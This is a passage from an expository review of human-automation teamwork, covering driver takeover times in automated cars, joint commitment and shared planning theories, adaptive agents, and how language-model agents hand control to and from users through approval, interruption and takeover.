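The drivers disagreed about how predictable handoffs were. One said her car never disengaged without a reason, because she had worked out that it did so when it lacked the right input. Others found handoffs frightening, including a man whose system switched off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. They may have disagreed partly because they drove on different roads, but the first driver could also use her explanation to anticipate when she would need to take over.

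Several drivers had experienced "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason, and could only guess at the cause. One suspected the shadows of overpasses, and another wondered whether the camera mistook something for a hole. A driver who does not know why the car is braking cannot tell whether to override it or look for a hazard it has detected. Inverse planning would also have trouble explaining the braking, since it assumes that actions make sense.

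Drivers also took control by accident. One described switching the system off by tapping the brake as he went into a corner, a reflex from years of ordinary driving. He also rested his elbow on the armrest to keep a steady pressure on the steering wheel, so that the car would detect his presence. The car treated that pressure as a sign of attention but a firmer grip as a decision to take over, even if he had only flinched.

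These accounts come from a small group of mostly male owners, and Perry and Ammari could obtain data logs from only one owner. The accounts cannot show how often such handoffs happen or whether the car gave a warning that the driver missed. They are better evidence of what drivers believe, and those beliefs affect when drivers intervene.

### From the warning to the first response

Engineers divide automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car also monitors its surroundings, and the driver may attend to something else but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Research on takeover time mostly concerns Level 3 and measures the interval between the request (or the hazard) and the driver's first response.

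The largest summary of takeover times is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, which combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster when the request included a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of practice suggests that a driver who has to take over only once in six months will be slower than the typical volunteer.

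Urgency also made drivers faster. When an experiment gives people five seconds to take over, their times partly reflect that deadline, so a short average does not show that people need only that long. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers resume control in a simulator when the car prompted them, with nothing in the road ahead to hurry them.

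| What the driver was doing | Median time to take over | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the car | about 4.6 seconds | 2.0 to 25.8 seconds |
| Reading a newspaper | about 6.1 seconds | 3.2 to 21.0 seconds |

The slowest drivers matter more to a designer than the median driver. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 860 metres in 25.8 seconds. If a car allowed only the average time in the 2019 review, many of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would not yet have taken control. But some drivers surely chose to take longer, since a driver in no danger may sensibly check the mirrors before touching the controls. The range is therefore a good guide to how long a planned handover should allow, such as at a motorway exit, but not to how fast people can react in an emergency.

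### From the first response to steady driving

A driver can touch the wheel by reflex without knowing which lanes are clear. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers then needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, many times longer than the usual takeover time. Their steering was steadier when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away.

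In the second condition, handovers were timed for moments when drivers were distracted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of predictability from that of attention. Drivers were slow to return to steady steering in both conditions. This implies that a driver can appear to have taken over successfully after three seconds but still control the car poorly for the next half-minute.

Part of the difficulty is physical. Popular Science's *New study* describes a 2016 Stanford University experiment, led by Holly Russell, in which drivers adapted to a car with more sensitive steering and then found it hard to return to the original settings. Ilana Nisky, one of the researchers, said the change had altered the drivers' internal representation of how the car would respond. In real driving, a similar mismatch could arise if a person last steered at low speed in town and took over at high speed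 on a wet motorway. The drivers did not have time to leave the road, so the experiment shows that their steering was disturbed but does not show that this causes crashes.

A study summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) also found weaker control in the middle of the scale. Drivers held a stable speed and steered consistently at Levels 0 and 5. At Level 3 they slowed down and steered less consistently, and their posture suggested that they were preparing to take over. Slowing down may have been a sensible way to gain time, but the less consistent steering is harder to justify.

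### Looking at the hazard and doing nothing

A test-track study at Volvo Cars suggests that a driver who is watching the road may not have completed the hardest steps. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a bag of rubbish in the road, which the automation did not avoid.

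The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and the car reminded them to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Drivers complied with the reminders, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites this experiment as a case of people trusting machines even after being warned not to. That is fair, but "trust" covers several different failures. Unlike the operator in Tempe, these drivers were still watching. They saw the object and apparently expected the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends mainly on understanding that one needs to act, and that looking at the threat and holding the wheel cannot replace that understanding.

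The drivers' expectation was wrong but easy to explain. For half an hour, the car had responded whenever they could see that it needed to. A driver who could see a stationary car might reasonably infer that the automation had detected it too. The automation gave no warning because it had not recognised the problem, and the lack of a warning looked like confirmation of that inference, as in the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown.

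People also build their models of a car from unrepresentative events. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees had seen his car swerve around a deer and also drive straight through large boxes and potholes. A driver who had seen only the deer would expect the car to avoid the boxes. Another interviewee had concluded that his car avoided only things that looked like cones. That theory is probably too crude, but it errs in the safer direction because it leads him to expect trouble.

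The study took place on a test track, where participants may have assumed that Volvo would not let them come to harm. Some might have reacted sooner on a public road. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how often drivers would crash than about whether drivers who are watching the road can be relied on to react, and 21 cases are enough to answer the second question.

### Monitoring and warning the driver

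Driver monitoring uses cameras or steering wheel sensors to check whether a person is paying attention. It addresses the failure in Tempe but not the one at Volvo, because the Volvo drivers would have passed the check. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports two recent studies in which drivers did not always stay engaged despite monitoring and reminders.

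Constant supervision can also wear people out. One of the interviewed drivers said he was always a fraction of a second away from grabbing the wheel, and found it exhausting. Supervising then adds to the fatigue that makes it harder to keep following what the car is doing, particularly on long journeys where nothing goes wrong.

Better warnings help at an earlier step. The 2019 meta-analysis supports adding sound or vibration to a visual signal, and the U.S. Department of Transportation summary recommends combining all three. But drivers switch off warnings they find useless. One interviewee had disabled her lane-departure alerts because local roads seemed to be designed for drivers to cut corners a little. This is another case of the fixed-threshold problem, since an alert can correctly detect that a car has crossed a lane marking when crossing it poses no danger.

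A warning could also explain more. According to Michigan Robotics' *Human-Robot Interaction & Teaming News*, a 2019 University of Michigan study found that drivers trusted an automated car more, and performed better on a task other than driving, when it gave them more information about upcoming situations. A driver who knows that nothing will happen for ten minutes can safely concentrate on something else, but the same trust would be harmful if the car missed a hazard and the driver had to take over without warning. A warning about what the car cannot do, such as "no lane markings ahead, steer now", would be more useful to someone who has just looked up than general reassurance beforehand, though it still depends on the car detecting its own limit.

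### Keeping a hand in the steering

Another approach is to avoid a complete transfer. In cooperative steering, the driver can make small adjustments within the lane without switching the automation off. The driver stays physically involved, so intervening means steering a little harder rather than starting to steer. This should also reduce accidental takeovers, because a small movement of the wheel no longer triggers a full transfer of control.

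IIHS surveyed owners of partially automated cars about situations that would make most drivers nervous. Compared with other owners, those whose cars allowed cooperative steering were 40% to 48% less likely to answer that they would stay hands-free. The questions were hypothetical, though, and people who buy different makes of car may already differ in caution. Most drivers believed their cars allowed cooperative steering, whether or not this was true. Some of those who are wrong will eventually nudge the wheel slightly and find that the automation has stopped steering.

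### Transferring control gradually

If a full transfer is necessary, the car can at least spread it over several seconds. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) models the driver and the car as players in a cooperative game. Both apply force to the steering wheel to follow the same path, but they weigh deviations from the path and steering effort differently. At every moment, the method calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of steering actions in which neither player would gain by changing only its own action.

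Control shifts because the method changes how much each player cares about staying on the path. A number α, between 0 and 1, gives the driver's share:

driver's weight = α × the driver's maximum weight

car's weight = (1 − α) × the car's maximum weight

When α is 0, the car does the work, and when it is 1, the driver does. An abrupt handover raises α from 0 to 1 in one step. Other versions raise it steadily or along a curve, or hold it at 0.5 throughout the transition. The adaptive version responds to how well the driver is doing:

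α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × distance from the path + k₂ × error in heading, 1)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each error. A driver who is exactly on the path has a share of 0.5. If the errors add 0.2 to the sum in brackets, the driver's share falls to 0.3 and the car helps more. If they add 0.5 or more, the driver's share falls to zero.

In one simulation, a car at 120 km/h had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle, with the transition lasting five seconds. In another, a double lane change, the car also had to return to its original lane. The abrupt handover gave the largest total error in both. In the double lane change, equal sharing reduced the error by 10.64%, and the adaptive method reduced it by a further 14.44%. In an example based on one driver, the driver's steering input ranged from −3.2 to 2.1 with the abrupt handover and from −1.8 to 1.0 with the adaptive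 one.

Those figures describe simulated drivers. Shehmar and colleagues used recordings of ten people aged 23 to 32 steering a simulator along a set path to estimate how much each person cared about different kinds of error. None of the ten experienced a takeover, which the researchers leave to future work. The simulated drivers also knew the correct path from the start, so they never had to look up or work out what was happening. The results are relevant to steadying the car, the last step of a takeover, but hardly to the earlier steps.

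The formula has two further weaknesses. It never gives the driver more than half the control during the transition, so even a perfect driver's share jumps from 0.5 to 1 at the end. It also measures error against the car's own reference path, so a driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian the car has not detected will appear to be steering badly and will lose influence despite being right. The method needs to distinguish a struggling driver from one who disagrees with the car's path, which requires information about the driver's goals and beliefs as well as the car's position.

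A system could also adapt its share of control to the person's workload instead of their error. *Design and Evaluation of a Workload-Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Framework* tested this with eight people who shared the steering of a simulated, remotely operated vehicle. They used less effort when the system adjusted its share to their workload. The experiment made the course harder or easier to see by changing how often the screen refreshed, so it is weak evidence about a driver who has been reading a newspaper and must take back control.

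### Signalling intent through the wheel

In ordinary shared steering, a driver who feels the wheel pull to the left does not know whether the car is making a small correction or starting to change lanes. *Communication is a Two-Way Street* (Baez, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes a steering wheel that addresses this by changing shape in the driver's grip. The driver and the car still share the steering through the turning force, while the changing shape separately signals what the car is about to do.

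Pravda.ru describes in more detail a steering wheel developed by the same two institutions, with air chambers at the ten o'clock and two o'clock positions. Before turning, the car inflates the chamber on the side of the planned turn. The driver can press the chamber down to object, and the car can respond with pulses of air to signal that the turn should go ahead. This lets the driver oppose one manoeuvre without switching off the automation.

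In an exploratory experiment with 30 participants, *Communication is a Two-Way Street* found that adding the shape-changing signal to shared steering improved the team's performance. Coordination was difficult because the driver and the car had competing objectives and limited information about each other's. However, the participants were already steering, and a signal in the grip can reach only a driver whose hands are on the wheel. It would therefore be better at preventing a sudden takeover than at helping a driver through one. Pravda.ru also reports less emergency braking, faster recovery of trust after errors, and a risk that drivers would rely on the wheel too much, but it gives no figures and names no paper for these claims.

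### When the driver does not respond

All these methods can fail if the driver is asleep or ill. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, therefore specifies what an approved Level 3 lane-keeping system must do if the driver does not respond to its request to take over. The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The system must first check that the driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs, such as head movements, blinking or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. If it cannot find them, it must warn the driver at once. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the system must ask the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

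A transition demand must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, generally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. The car can start the manoeuvre sooner if there is a severe failure, and it performs a separate emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. If the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the road section where it may operate, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

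At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and needs roughly another 160 metres to stop at the maximum normal braking. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took more than 20 seconds to take over, so a car could begin to slow while a healthy driver was still getting ready. Slowing too early is a nuisance, but it is a much smaller problem than a car giving up control when nobody has taken over.

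To prevent accidental takeovers, the regulation also requires that steering override the system only when it passes a threshold that accounts for force and duration. The drivers whose automation switched off when they flinched or tapped the brake were using assistance systems that these rules don't cover.

In the notation of the Electric Elves, the regulation prescribes the strategy HA, in which the agent always decides to stop. Stopping is a tolerable fallback on many roads, though less so in the fast lane of a motorway or just beyond a blind bend. The strategy also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The automation in the Volvo experiment issued no request, so a rule about unanswered requests would not have prevented those crashes.

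## Agreeing on goals and roles, and changing the agreement

UN Regulation 157 can fix the terms of a takeover in advance because the choice is simply between somebody driving and the car stopping. Most teams have to work out their goals and roles for themselves, then change the agreement as the work goes on. The agreement has to be firm enough for each party to rely on, but flexible enough to change when circumstances do.

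### What it takes to be committed together

Suppose Alice agrees to drive ahead of Bob and lead him home from a party until he knows the way. Each intends to do this as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends it. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that these intentions are not enough to make a convoy. Alice may realise on the way that she doesn't know where Bob lives. A rational person gives up a goal that she believes is impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops Alice from speeding off and leaving Bob behind. Bob may recognise a street, decide that the goal has been achieved, and pull over.

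The arrangement is fragile even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that either could. If Alice makes an odd turn, Bob may conclude that she can no longer lead him. If Bob stops because of car trouble, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. Bob may avoid stopping because he fears she would misread it.

Levesque and colleagues first define commitment for one person. Someone committed to a goal believes that it has not yet been achieved and wants it to be. They keep wanting it until they believe that it has been achieved, that it never can be, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone. Simply replacing each belief with a mutual belief, which both parties hold and know each other to hold, would extend the definition to a team but make it contradictory. If Alice privately discovers that the goal is impossible, she has to drop it, but the definition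 requires her and her teammate to share it until they both know it is impossible.

Their solution allows each member's goal to change form. At the start, both parties mutually believe that the goal is unachieved and that they both want it. From then on, each of them must be in one of three states:

- They do not believe the goal has been achieved, and they want it to be.
- They believe it has been achieved, and they want both parties to know this.
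- They believe it never can be achieved, and they want both parties to know this.

A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action together. The commitment lasts until the parties mutually believe that they have succeeded, that they cannot succeed, or that the reason for the goal has gone. A driver in a convoy who privately learns that it has succeeded or failed therefore still has to tell the other driver. The duty to signal before dropping out, which is part of the Basic Compact, follows from what it means to be jointly committed.

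Bob also cannot abandon the convoy merely because he suspects that Alice has. He has to keep following until they both know whether the convoy is still on, which is reasonable because he can count on her to tell him if he is wasting his time.

Under a joint commitment, the captain on the flight to Miami would have had to tell his dispatcher that he was abandoning their agreed route, even though he saw no danger in the change. The dispatcher could then have objected in time.

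This theory helps less when one party cannot be reached, because it assumes that the two can always arrive at mutual belief eventually. The duty to speak also begins only when a party believes that something has changed. In the Volvo experiment, the automation had not recognised the stationary car as a problem, so it would have had nothing to report.

Keeping each other informed takes effort. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue that agents accept this effort because it lets them share a load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. They do not count ordinary traffic as teamwork, because drivers can coordinate by following the rules of the road without a joint commitment. Klein and colleagues take a broader view of coordination, which includes people whose only common goal is to cooperate so that each can achieve their own goals. The broader view suits many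 AI systems better, because a system that serves several people may have to work with someone whose goals it only partly shares.

### When somebody else makes the agreement

Joint commitment requires each driver to know that the other is committed, and an intermediary may not provide that knowledge. In Klein and colleagues' example, an intermediary mentions to Alice that Bob will be following her, but Bob is not sure that she has agreed. His doubt can lead to the same misunderstandings as before, and a momentary wrong turn by either driver could end the convoy.

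Even if the intermediary told both drivers the truth, each would know the plan but not what the other had heard. If they talk directly, each hears the other agree, and they can settle what the agreement requires. Alice would have to slow down, stay behind knots of traffic and refuse a shorter route that would be hard for Bob to follow. Being told "Bob will be behind you" does not necessarily commit her to any of that.

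A similar gap can arise when a manager sets up an AI agent for a team and describes its role in a briefing. The members know what the agent is supposed to do, but not whether its instructions match the briefing or whether it has any record of what they expect. The agent could state its role to the people who will rely on it and let them correct it, which would be a form of grounding that takes little effort.

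### Plans that are shared but unfinished

Two parties can be committed to a goal without knowing how to reach it. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, address this with SharedPlans, a model of what the members of a group must believe and intend when they plan together. Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan, they need:

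1. a mutual belief about the recipe, meaning the set of steps, which may still be incomplete;
2. individual intentions that the dinner be made and that the other person succeed in their part;
3. an individual or collaborative plan for each subtask.

Any of these plans can be partial. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and her plan for finding one may be to call her mother or look in a cookbook. Under the model, she needs only some idea of how to proceed. Kate and Dan don't need to know the details of each other's individual plans, though they must both know how they will make the dessert. If one of them cannot do an assigned step, the shared plan becomes less complete and they revise it.

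The commitment to help comes from a distinction between two kinds of intention. Dan intends to whip the egg whites for the dessert, so he has to work out how. Kate intends that he succeed. She doesn't have to work out the method for him, but she has reason to leave him the mixer when he needs it, to avoid asking him to plant the vegetable garden at the same time, and to discuss the problem if the egg whites won't whip. The convoy theory would require Dan to tell Kate if the dessert became impossible, while SharedPlans also gives her a reason to help before that happens.

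These intentions also affect Kate's own choices. Suppose she considers making spinach squares, which need the only lasagna pan. She already intends that Dan succeed with the lasagna, and she cannot knowingly hold conflicting intentions, so she considers mushroom puffs instead.

This works only if she knows about the conflict. Letting each cook keep the details private saves a lot of talk, but both may then be counting on the same pan. A human-AI team faces the same choice about how much of each party's plan to share. Grosz and Kraus also require agents to believe that they can succeed at whatever they intend, which they admit is too strong. A cook, for example, can intend to make a soufflé while doubting that it will rise.

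Grosz and Kraus's model builds collaboration out of individual beliefs and intentions. They argue that a group mental state would seem to require all potential collaborators to be designed together. That would be a serious obstacle for a person and a piece of software, so their model is better suited to human-AI teams. However, they wrote it as a specification for designers, not a program to run.

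### Why a finished plan leaves no room for negotiation

Traditional planning software takes a set of goals and returns a plan as if it covered every situation. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) argues that this approach is incompatible with good coordination. An agent that cannot represent, reason about and change its goals will get in the way when the team has to adapt.

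Suppose Dan gives such a planner three goals (appetizer, lasagna and dessert, all by seven o'clock) and receives a timetable. Kate then says she would rather skip the dessert and cook without rushing. The planner cannot take her suggestion into account, because it treats the goals as fixed. It also cannot offer a compromise, such as a simpler dessert, unless somebody has entered that as a goal. Dan and Kate therefore have to do all the negotiating themselves. If they agree to skip the dessert, Dan can remove it and run the planner again, but unless he also enters what each of them has already done, the new timetable may schedule finished work or interrupt Kate halfway through a step.

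Typical planning systems leave out much of what planning together involves. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, reports James Allen's finding that these systems supported only one kind of interaction, adding a new course of action, which accounted for less than 25% of the interactions. Much of the rest involved summarising, clarifying, or discussing how to approach the problem.

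Allen and George Ferguson designed collaboration managers to support more of this work. These are software agents that keep an overall picture of the situation and the plan, as far as the members' reports allow. A manager looks for failures that are becoming more likely, assesses members' proposed changes, and reassigns tasks. If an agent can't solve a problem, the manager can recruit a more capable one to replan. It also adapts its messages to the recipient, for instance by showing a person a graphical display. When something changes, members will have carried out different amounts of the original plan, so the manager has to let them renegotiate while the work is under way. Some current coding agents likewise show people a plan and let them edit it.

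In the kitchen, a collaboration manager could treat Kate's suggestion as a proposal. It could work out how much time skipping the dessert would save, notice that Dan has already whipped the egg whites, and ask whether they would accept a simpler dessert that used the whites. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe what collaboration managers do but report no results on whether teams work better with them.

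Coactive design applies the same principle to the agents themselves by designing them around how the parties depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues separate three properties that a single scale of autonomy would combine: whether an agent can do a task by itself, whether it has the authority to do so, and whether it can support interdependent work. A robot might be able and allowed to cross a building alone but have no way to accept a warning that a corridor is blocked. Interdependent work requires matching abilities in both parties. If one party needs to know the other's progress, the other must be able to report it, and if a person can help with navigation, the robot's navigation program must be able to take advice.

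Some of the dependence is what Johnson and colleagues call "soft", meaning that a party could finish without the other's contribution, such as the message "I'm running late", but might act differently with it. In a pilot study, they asked 12 people, in teams of two to eight, to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in, but could talk freely. About 60% of their communication consisted of progress updates and news of where blocks were, although they could have finished without being told where blocks were. When the order was simple, players mostly discussed block locations and who would do what. As the order became more complex, progress updates became the main topic.

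Assigning roles was therefore only a small part of keeping the team coordinated. The study was preliminary and included no AI, so it indicates what people tell each other, not what they would want to hear from an agent. The players also had reason to talk because they could not see each other's rooms, whereas messages helped little in the burger kitchen, where both cooks could see everything.

### Facts, plans and interests

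Parties who want to change a plan may disagree for different reasons. Mirsky and colleagues argue that uncertainty about facts calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. A single conversation can involve all three.

Suppose an AI manages a workshop's 3D printer for several teams. Priya asks it to print a prototype overnight, starting at 8 p.m. on Wednesday, so that she has it by Friday. She thinks the job will take eight hours, while the AI estimates 14. This is a question of fact, so the AI looks up the log of the last run, which took 14 hours, and Priya accepts the figure. If they had compromised on 11 hours, she would have got an unfinished part.

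Priya then suggests printing the part in two halves on separate nights and gluing them together, while the AI proposes a single long run. Both want a sturdy part by Friday, so they can judge the plans by that standard. They choose the single run because a glued joint might break when people handle the prototype.

But a 14-hour run would end at 10 a.m. on Thursday, and another team has booked the printer from 8 a.m. More evidence about printing times cannot settle who should have those two hours. If Priya is willing to give up her Friday afternoon slot, the AI could offer it to the other team, which could accept, refuse or ask for something else. The AI has no use for the printer, so the conflict is between the people the AI serves. If it simply announced the "best" schedule, it would hide whose interests had prevailed. Mirsky and colleagues see this danger in combining several people's positions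 into one recommendation.

#### Making the moves explicit

Researchers in argumentation have developed dialogue protocols that govern such exchanges. A protocol specifies which moves the parties can make, what they commit themselves to, what counts as relevant and when the dialogue ends. For the printer, the rules might look like this:

| | Inquiry | Deliberation | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
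| Question | How long will the print take? | One run or two halves? | Who gets the printer from 8 to 10 a.m.? |
| Moves | Make a claim, ask for evidence, challenge, withdraw | Propose, compare, revise | Offer, refuse, make a counteroffer |
| Commitment | Support the claim or withdraw it | Carry out the agreed plan | Honour an accepted offer |
| End | The evidence settles the question or runs out | Both accept a plan | Both accept an offer, or one withdraws |

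Recording these commitments lets the parties build on what they have settled. Once Priya has accepted the 14-hour estimate, neither has to argue for it again when they compare plans. If she later relies on her original figure, the AI can point out the inconsistency.

An argumentation framework adds rules for deciding which claims to accept. The log showing 14 hours counts against Priya's claim that the print will take eight. If she now remembers that the log is from an older, larger version of the part, and nobody can rebut this, it defeats the argument from the log and her claim is accepted again. An eight-hour print would finish at 4 a.m., so the conflict with the other team disappears. A system that had recorded only the final schedule would have no record that the dispute over Thursday morning depended on the log.

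Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with systems that debate for a fixed number of rounds and then take a majority vote or ask a language model to judge. Those methods produce an answer but may not show which evidence supports it or why the opposing claims failed.

A formal protocol does not guarantee a sound result. Priya will speak in ordinary sentences, which a language model has to turn into claims and objections. If the model misses her remark about the older part, the framework will follow its rules and still conclude that the print takes 14 hours. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend letting users see the evidence behind each claim and correct the premises. Checking takes time, so it makes more sense for decisions that affect several people than for choosing who will fetch a plate.

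### Adapting without discussion

People often work out their roles by watching each other. But when both parties adapt, each is responding to someone who is also changing, and they may never settle their roles. Two of the adaptive agents in Mu and colleagues' choice game kept clashing for this reason.

In 2016, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed a bounded-memory model of mutual adaptation between a person and a robot. The robot estimates how willing the person is to change, then either leads them towards its own way of doing the task or yields to theirs.

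In an invented example, a person and a robot are carrying a table and pull towards different doors. The robot's route is worth 10 to the team and the person's is worth 7. Each time both insist, the team loses 2. The robot assigns equal probability to the person being flexible (giving way 80% of the time) and stubborn (giving way 20% of the time), so it estimates a 50% chance that they will give way. Insisting once, then yielding if necessary, has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 7.5, slightly better than the 7 from yielding at once.

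If the person refuses, the probability that they are stubborn rises to 80%, and the chance that they will give way next time falls to 32%. Insisting again would be worth 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 5, or 6.6, so the robot should yield and accept 7. (The loss from the first clash is the same either way.)

The person may instead refuse because they know that the robot's door is locked. A robot that can attribute a refusal only to stubbornness would yield, which is right in this case, but it would wrongly expect the person to be stubborn about the next table.

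#### Training agents with partners who adapt

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies how two cooks agree on a goal in a version of *Overcooked* with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook. The cooks cannot communicate, so they have to settle on the same salad by watching each other over several attempts.

An agent that has practised only with fixed partners does not learn how its own behaviour changes theirs. Two agents that learn together can instead develop private habits that nobody else understands. In these experiments, agents trained together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones.

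NestRL trains agents in stages. The researchers first write simple partners that always follow a set approach. They train a second group of agents to adapt to these partners, then freeze that group. The frozen agents can still respond to what a partner does, but they no longer learn new habits. Finally, the researchers train the main agent with the frozen group. The main agent practices with partners that adapt, but it cannot invent a private code with them.

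Biswas and colleagues tried this training on six agent designs and tested them with unfamiliar simulated partners that adapted. Success rates rose from 35–63% with the original training to 68–92%. The researchers' own design improved from 63% to 82%, and three of the others did better still, so the training seems to matter more than the design. Comparisons across individual partners confirmed the improvement for four of the six designs. But the test favoured the new training, because the researchers had produced the test partners the same way as the training partners.

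The agents also developed recognisable roles. Those in the second group learned to wait, committing to a salad after their fixed partner in 85.5% of attempts. The main agent learned to lead partners like these, committing first in 79.6% of attempts. When it led, the partner followed its choice 84% of the time.

In a harder version, some partners could make only certain salads. The main agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it, apparently to see how the partner would react. When the ingredient did not suit the partner, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of attempts. It succeeded in 21% of the attempts where it switched and in none where it didn't. It succeeded in 77% of attempts overall, so most of its successes must have come when its first choice was suitable.

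The researchers also tested NestRL with 25 people, who each made ten attempts with it and ten with PACE, a rival agent. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6% of attempts, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (*p* = 0.024). The success rate of NestRL teams rose over each round of five attempts, while that of PACE teams stayed flat. People also felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive.

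This is better evidence than the simulations, but it does not show who was adapting. The success rate may have risen because the agent was learning about the person, because the person was learning to follow the agent, or both. Comparing NestRL with PACE also does not isolate the effect of the training, because their designs differ. In the simulations, PACE did as well as NestRL after the same training.

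This agent could have trouble working with a person who also prefers to lead. Biswas and colleagues did not model partners who reason more deeply than the second group, and they acknowledge that people may not adapt through this kind of reasoning. They cite a result by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner, so any such agent has to assume something about how people adapt.

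### Whether adaptation makes an agent harder to predict

Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that people may hesitate to adapt to an agent whose own adaptations make it hard to predict. A team could then lose more from the person's caution than it gains from the agent's flexibility. They did not test this argument, and better training does not directly answer it.

The NestRL experiment counts somewhat against the strong form of the objection, since people did better with the agent they found more adaptive. But the experiment tested ten short attempts rather than months of working together, and the researchers did not ask people to predict what the agent would do next. The agent may also have succeeded partly because it was predictable. In simulations where every partner could make every salad, the agent stuck to a single salad in 89% of attempts, which gave its partner a clear lead to follow.

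An agent can change its actions and remain predictable if its partner understands the rule behind the changes. A relay runner may start more slowly when the incoming runner is tired, and a teammate who knows this can rely on it. Some users of the Electric Elves learned to arrive a minute or two early because they understood when Friday would postpone a meeting. The pilots whose automation deleted their altitude limits did not understand the rule behind that change.

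Designers can reduce the conflict by limiting what adapts and making changes visible. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that explicit policies make an agent more predictable in the areas they cover. A calendar assistant might learn which hours a person prefers for meetings but never cancel one without permission. It could also announce a new habit before adopting it, such as no longer offering Friday afternoons, and let the person refuse. With these restrictions, the assistant would adapt more slowly and interrupt the person more often.

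An experiment could test the objection by giving two groups the same adaptive agent and having it announce its changes to only one of them. Researchers would ask both groups to predict the agent's next action, and would record how far people kept adjusting their own behaviour to the agent. If Klein, Woods and colleagues are right, the group that heard no announcements should predict the agent less accurately and gradually stop adapting to it.

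## Approval, interruption and takeover in language-model agents

A calendar assistant can announce a change in its behavior and wait for a reply, but an agent that writes code or browses the web may take hundreds of actions in one task, too many to discuss one by one. Designers therefore provide a few fixed ways to pass control between the user and the agent. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems and found visible plans, approval rules, interruption and takeover among their common features. Agents also stop to ask users questions.

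| | Who starts it | What the other party needs to know | What happens to actions under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | The agent, or a person who asks for a plan | The goal, the steps and the assumptions behind them | Usually there are none yet |
| Approval | The agent, or a rule that stops it | The exact action, its target and whether anyone can undo it | The action waits, but earlier ones have taken effect |
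| Agent's question | The agent | What is unclear, the options, and what the agent will do if nobody answers | Work pauses, or continues on parts that don't depend on the answer |
| Interruption | The person | What has finished and what is still running | The system aborts the current step, finishes it or reverses it |
| Takeover | The person, or an agent that is stuck | The state of the browser or workspace, and later what the person changed | They should stop first, or the two may undo each other's work |

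Misunderstandings are easiest to correct during plan review, but an approved plan doesn't determine everything the agent does afterward. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an agent's path emerges as it works, because intermediate results redirect it. Approval before an action can catch steps that were not in the plan. An agent asks a question when it lacks information rather than permission, and thresholds like Horvitz's can help it decide when asking is worthwhile.

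Interruption pauses or stops the agent, while takeover gives the person direct control. OpenAI's Operator lets the person take over the environment the agent works in, and a system called Cocoa lets them take over individual steps of the agent's work. Stopping the agent may not stop what it has started, because a command may keep running on another machine. Feng and colleagues leave open whether a system should abort at once, finish the current step or roll back. The answer probably depends on the action. Stopping halfway through copying a file does little harm, but a half-finished change to a database may leave it unusable.

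Privacy protections can limit what the agent learns during a transfer. On sensitive sites such as banks, Operator enters a "watch mode" in which the person must supervise directly and the agent stops taking its regular screenshots. If the person does something on the page then, they may have to tell the agent about it afterwards. Feng and colleagues also caution that a person required to watch may not be paying attention, a known problem with partly automated cars.

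### A coding task handed over and back

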